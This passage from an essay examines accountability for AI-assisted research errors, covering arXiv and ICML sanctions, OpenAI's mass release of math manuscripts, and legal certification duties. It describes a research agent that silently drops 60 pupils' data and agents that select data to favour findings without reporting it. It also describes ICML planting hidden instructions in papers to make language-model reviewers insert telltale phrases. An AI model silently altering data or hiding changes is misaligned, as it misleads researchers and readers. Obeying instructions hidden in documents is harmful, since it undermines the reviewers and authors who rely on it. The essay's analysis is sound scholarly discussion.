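arXiv, the website where many physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review, now punishes this severely. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose submission contains incontrovertible evidence that they did not check a language model's output. Invented references count as evidence, and so does a leftover remark from the chatbot, such as an offer to make further changes. After the year is up, the authors may post only papers that a reputable peer-reviewed venue has already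 accepted. A moderator has to report the evidence, a section chair has to confirm it, and the authors can appeal. arXiv holds each author responsible for a paper's entire contents, so a ban could reach a co-author who never opened the bibliography.

Conferences mostly respond by rejecting the paper rather than banning the person. ICLR warned authors before its 2026 meeting that it could reject a submission without review if it contained falsehoods from a language model. ICML acted against reviewers who used AI after agreeing not to. Its organisers hid instructions in the papers that would make a language model insert particular phrases into its review, and people then checked the reviews in which those phrases appeared. ICML reported 795 reviews that broke this agreement, by 506 reviewers, and rejected 497 papers connected with those reviewers, including papers whose co-authors had no part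 in the reviews.

### Why a wrong inference is harder to punish

Anyone with a search engine can check in a few minutes whether a reference exists, without the authors' data or any knowledge of the field. If they can't find it, there are few innocent explanations beyond a mistyped title. ICML's hidden phrases gave its organisers similarly clear evidence.

To prove that the tutoring agent was wrong to drop 60 pupils, a critic would need the original file, the code and probably the log. They would also need to know enough statistics to see why the timing of the exclusion matters, and enough about the tutoring scheme to judge whether those pupils really took part. Even then, the author could reply that the exclusion was reasonable, and might be right. A committee that punishes only what it can prove will therefore catch careless bibliographies but miss misleading p-values, which do more harm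 to anyone deciding whether to pay for tutoring.

Dietterich's argument for the ban partly answers this. If the authors did not check that their references exist, readers have no reason to trust the rest of the paper. It is fair to infer wider neglect from a bad reference, but a clean list does not show that the rest of the work was done carefully. The tutoring paper could have had a perfect bibliography from the start. Software can look up every citation, and Jha and colleagues' drafting rules eliminated one model's invented references altogether. As such tools spread, authors will be able to pass this test without being any more careful about their analysis.

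### Errors that are not misconduct

*AI in research* (2026), an article on the news site of the publisher Frontiers, argues against treating every AI-related problem as misconduct. It notes that AI use is now normal but the limits of acceptable use remain unclear.

US federal rules already distinguish honest error from research misconduct. They define misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and require investigators to show that the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. For research funded by the Public Health Service, recklessness means indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism.

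Falsification includes omitting data so that the record misrepresents the research, which fits what happened to the 60 pupils. The researcher did not know about the omission, so the case would depend on whether they were reckless, given what they knew about agents. A first-time user might have had no idea that an agent could drop data without any warning, but someone who had read Gunsilius and colleagues' experiments on agents' false findings would have a much weaker excuse for not counting the pupils. The excuse gets weaker for everyone as such findings become common knowledge.

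Restraint also has a practical benefit, because a researcher who discovers the missing pupils a year after publication has a reason to keep quiet if reporting them would bring an accusation of misconduct. But too much restraint could make "the AI did it" a standard excuse. Journals can avoid both problems by correcting the paper whatever the cause of the error, and reserving penalties for things the author did, such as ignoring a warning or hiding the error after finding it.

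### OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics manuscripts on 6 October 2026 tested these arrangements on a much larger scale. The manuscripts covered 372 problems and all came from an unreleased model. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reported that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The model attempted about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so it produced results on roughly 9% of them.

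OpenAI named no individual authors, and its October announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, lists its author as "OpenAI". When the company released ten earlier results in August, it said in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent both the system's contribution and real human intellectual work. Staff had helped to prepare those manuscripts and formalise the proofs, and the company wrote that "we take responsibility for their correctness". The October announcement does not repeat that sentence.

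#### What had been checked

All ten results in August came with a formal proof in Lean. In October, about 42% of the results had a complete one, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), which leaves roughly 216 of the 372 without. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems, and some of the code later turned out to state something other than the paper's main theorem. OpenAI did not hide that some results lacked formal proofs, and *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, quotes its warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

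On 7 October, less than a day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. At least one concerned Weil classes, a topic in algebraic geometry. OpenAI attached an explanation of the fault to each withdrawn paper. It also revised 14 others, repairing proofs, correcting statements and clarifying assumptions, according to a Chinese news report, 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026). A spokesperson described the process as iterative and said the company corrects errors where it can and otherwise withdraws the paper.

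This correction was fast and open. Human authors can take years to withdraw a paper, and many never do. A single wrong sign led to three withdrawals, which shows how errors spread when one system writes many papers that build on each other. The withdrawal rate of 0.4% (three of 722) is a poor guide to how many errors remain, because it reflects only what people had found in one day. One mathematician reading a manuscript a week would need about 14 years to read them all.

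#### Complaints about credit

Disputes about credit, unlike a sign error, often have no definite answer. After the August release, the mathematician Steven Miller said that OpenAI's proof about packing spheres in high dimensions relied on an argument from a 2016 paper by Miller and a collaborator, and presented it as new. Howlett, in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, quotes Miller as seeing a systematic pattern that points to misconduct. Francesco Fournier-Facio, who studies group theory, found that another result combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. But Fournier-Facio blamed the company's publicity, and thought its mathematicians had done their best to attribute those ideas in the paper itself. OpenAI had announced that there had been no progress on the main result of the problems for at least a decade, and it later reworded that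 claim.

A dispute in September over AI-assisted proofs concerned which people to name as authors. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been working with AI on the equations of fluid flow before OpenAI announced its own result. The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) reports Buckmaster's allegation that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck proposed leaving Alpöge off a possible joint paper because Alpöge works for Anthropic, a competitor. Buckmaster and Bubeck give different accounts of their private conversations.

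Plagiarism is a hard concept to apply to a model. The model may reproduce an idea it absorbed in training or arrive at the idea independently, and its operator may be unable to tell which. A rule based on intent would then find nobody at fault. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) proposed a better rule. Its members are nine unpaid mathematicians and physicists who formed an independent group after OpenAI approached some of them about an advisory board. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) says that a company should search the literature and cite whoever introduced an idea first, even if its model found the idea independently. An outsider can check that search without knowing how the model arrived at the idea.

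Citations were one of several matters on which the group gave advice before the October release. OpenAI followed some of it.

| What AGMAI recommended | What OpenAI did in October |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use | Declined, because it considers such testing important for developing its tools |
| Publish the prompts and a summary of the reasoning for every result | Published both for ten results |
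| Formalise proofs as far as possible | Provided complete Lean proofs for about 42% of results and promised more |
| Explain how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Published statistics on attempted problems |
| Cite the papers that introduced each idea | Set up a protocol for citations and promised better ones in future releases |
| Use a scholarly repository that no AI company controls | Used GitHub while looking for a community-hosted alternative |
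| Pay for work that helps people to understand the results | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

### Whether a company can be the responsible author

OpenAI's argument from honesty is a good one. If it had put an employee's name on each manuscript, most of those people would have been honorary authors. The company chose the problems, ran the model and decided to publish, so it had more control over the release than any one employee. It also has money to repair any damage, and it will probably still exist when today's staff have left. COPE's objection that AI tools are not legal entities doesn't apply to a company.

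Mathematicians who object to company authorship appeal to a traditional norm. As AGMAI describes it, a paper's authors understand its argument, have verified it themselves and take full responsibility for it. Those who make important advances then travel to other universities to explain them and take questions. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Henry Wilton complains that OpenAI's refusal to name authors implies that mathematics is no longer a human endeavour. A company can send a representative to a seminar, but if nobody on its staff understands the proof, the representative can only pass questions to the model.

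A company also has less to lose on each paper. If a mathematician withdrew three papers in one day, colleagues would be suspicious of the rest of their work for years. The same withdrawals, among 722 manuscripts, barely affected how the others were received. OpenAI sells the kind of system that produced the proofs, so it has an incentive to publish many impressive results quickly and leave outsiders to find the errors.

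OpenAI's practice would not satisfy the medical journals' or ACM's rules on group authorship, but those rules did not apply because OpenAI did not submit the manuscripts to journals.

On balance, a company can be accountable for a proof but cannot supply the understanding that readers expect from an author. AGMAI effectively splits the role along these lines. If a mathematician fully understands a result, that person should publish it as usual. If nobody understands it yet, the company may release it, but must write it up properly, document how the model produced it and pay for the work of understanding it. This is more honest than naming an author who does not understand the proof. It would be better still if each manuscript stated whether anyone can explain the proof, as Heidari and Mohseni advise, and named an employee who could answer readers' questions about the checks.

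### Nobody to blame, or the wrong person

Andreas Matthias described part of this difficulty in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He started from the ordinary view that people are responsible for a machine only if they know how it will behave and can control it. The maker of a conventional machine sets its rules in advance, and an operator who follows the manual can predict what it will do. A learning machine can change its own rules while in use. In some cases neither the maker nor the operator can then predict its behaviour well enough to control it, so Matthias concluded that it would be unjust to hold either responsible. Society would have to give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot fill.

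The tutoring agent partly fits this description. Its developer did not program it to drop those 60 pupils, and the researcher did not ask it to. But people can foresee a kind of error without foreseeing a particular instance. The owner of a dog that has bitten three visitors cannot predict whom it will bite next or when, but should have put up a fence. Developers and researchers now know that agents sometimes select data in ways that favour a finding. They can decide whether to use an agent, what data it may alter and whether anything will alert them to a change. Matthias's gap therefore exists when a failure is new and surprising, but it shrinks each time the failure recurs.

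In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish worried that the nearest human operator in a complex automated system can absorb the blame for a failure, protecting the reputation of the technology and its makers. The name comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let coolant escape, but an indicator light on the control panel went out, which meant only that the system had told the valve to close. The operators relied on the panel, made matters worse and received much of the blame. Another case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots who rarely flew by hand at that altitude suddenly had to. They made errors that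 the design of the automation had helped to produce.

The p-value in the draft was something like that indicator light for the tutoring researcher. But the plant's operators had minutes to act, while the researcher had several weeks in which to open the data file. A researcher with that much time deserves more of the blame than an operator in an emergency, though not necessarily all of it.

Publishing rules close Matthias's responsibility gap by naming a human author in advance. This assigns responsibility correctly if that author had real power over the work. Otherwise, the author becomes a crumple zone, taking the blame for errors they had no real power to prevent. Under OpenAI's practice, by contrast, no junior mathematician took the blame for the sign error, but readers have no individual to question about it.

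### Sharing responsibility within a project

Research usually involves more than one person, so suppose the tutoring study did too. A doctoral student runs the agent. The supervisor chose it and wants a paper every month. The university bought the licence without testing the product, and the developer knows from internal tests that the agent sometimes removes data without reporting it. Each of the four had some influence over a different part of what led to the missing pupils.

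| Party | What it controlled | What it should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Doctoral student | The instructions, and whether to open the data and log | Not comparing the number of pupils before and after |
| Supervisor | The choice of agent, the deadline and the final approval | Setting a pace that left no time to check, and approving a paper without asking how the data were prepared |
| University | Which systems staff may use, their training, and what it rewards | Buying an untested system and counting papers when deciding promotions |
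| Developer | The agent's design and what it reports to users | Selling a product with a known fault and not warning customers |

The table divides blame, but the duty to correct the paper should not be divided in the same way, because readers who find an error need one person who cannot refer them to someone else. That person would usually be the supervisor, who has the authority to retract the paper and the job security to withstand a retraction. In practice, the student is the most likely to take blame that belongs partly to others, having typed the instructions and having the least power to refuse the deadline. An inquiry that starts with the person who ran the AI tool will find the student's mistake first and may stop there.

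Responsibility can also shift with the facts, which fixed percentages for each role would not reflect. If the agent had displayed a clear warning that it was dropping 60 pupils and the student had dismissed it, most of the developer's share would pass to the student. If the student had raised the warning with the supervisor, who replied that there was no time, most of that share would pass to the supervisor.

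Blame divided among four parties may be too weak to influence any of them. This is a serious concern with the developer, because a journal can ban a student but has no authority over a software company. A university has some authority as a customer. It could refuse to buy an agent unless the contract requires the developer to disclose known faults and log every change to a dataset, which would help the next study more than another warning to doctoral students.

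### Signatures that carry a duty to inquire

Authors who take responsibility for a paper seldom have to state what they did to justify that claim. Lawyers and company officers in the United States face stricter terms when they sign documents.

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers most papers that lawyers file in federal civil cases. By presenting one to the court, a lawyer certifies that its legal arguments are not frivolous and that its factual claims have evidence behind them or are likely to have it after further investigation. The lawyer must base this certification on knowledge and belief "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". A lawyer who sincerely believed a false statement can still be sanctioned if a reasonable inquiry would have exposed it.

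*Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in 2023, applied the rule to AI. Steven Schwartz had used ChatGPT to research a brief, and it invented several court decisions. Schwartz was not admitted to that court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief without reading the cases. The judge fined both lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000. The judge found nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but faulted the lawyers for abandoning their responsibilities and then standing by the cases after their opponents had questioned them. The judge suggested that the record would have looked quite different if the lawyers had admitted the problem early.

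Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify its annual and quarterly reports. They state that they have reviewed the report and that, as far as they know, it contains no material falsehood or misleading omission. Because no chief executive can check every invoice, the Act also makes the officers responsible for internal controls that bring important information to their attention. They must evaluate those controls, publish their conclusions, and tell the auditors about serious weaknesses and any fraud by people who run the controls.

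| | Rule 11 | Section 302 | Typical author's declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs | A lawyer, or a party without one | The chief executive and chief financial officer | The authors |
| What the signer must do first | Make a reasonable inquiry | Review the report and evaluate the controls behind it | Usually "review" the content, without further detail |
| Who looks for errors | The opposing side and the judge | Auditors and the regulator | Reviewers, and readers who take an interest |
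| Chance to correct | 21 days, if the other side asks for a sanction | The company can restate its accounts | A correction or retraction, with no deadline |
| Possible penalty | A fine or other sanction, normally extending to the firm | Civil action, with prison possible under a companion section | A retraction, a ban or an employer's inquiry |

The tutoring researcher would fare badly under Rule 11. What counts as reasonable depends on the stakes, the time available and how easy the check is, and counting the pupils would have been easy. The mathematician with the 40,000-line proof would fare better because they ran the proof checker and compared the formal statement with the conjecture. The 21-day period is also worth copying because it rewards people who fix mistakes promptly.

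Section 302 fits the supervisor of a large laboratory better. Someone who signs 50 papers a year cannot redo every analysis, but can be responsible for having a system that reports any change to a sample and for testing whether it works. The section's ban on misleading omissions would also cover the missing pupils, a kind of fault most author declarations do not mention.

Neither signature has worked perfectly in its own field. Lawyers have kept filing invented citations since *Mata*, and by spring 2026 a worldwide database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin contained more than 1,000 cases, many involving people without a lawyer. Company officers' certification depends on what they knew, so they can defend themselves by claiming ignorance. Richard Scrushy, the former head of the healthcare company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial for false certification under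 the Act. Several of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to their part in the fraud, but Scrushy's lawyers argued that subordinates had concealed it from him, and in 2005 a jury acquitted him.

Journals would also have trouble copying the way law and finance enforce these duties. In court, the other side has a strong incentive to look up every case a lawyer cites, and a listed company has to pay an independent auditor. Nobody has a comparable incentive to recount the pupils in a tutoring study. If an author's signature carried a duty of inquiry, someone would therefore need to test whether the author had met it, perhaps by choosing a few papers at random and asking the authors for the file, the log and an account of what they checked.
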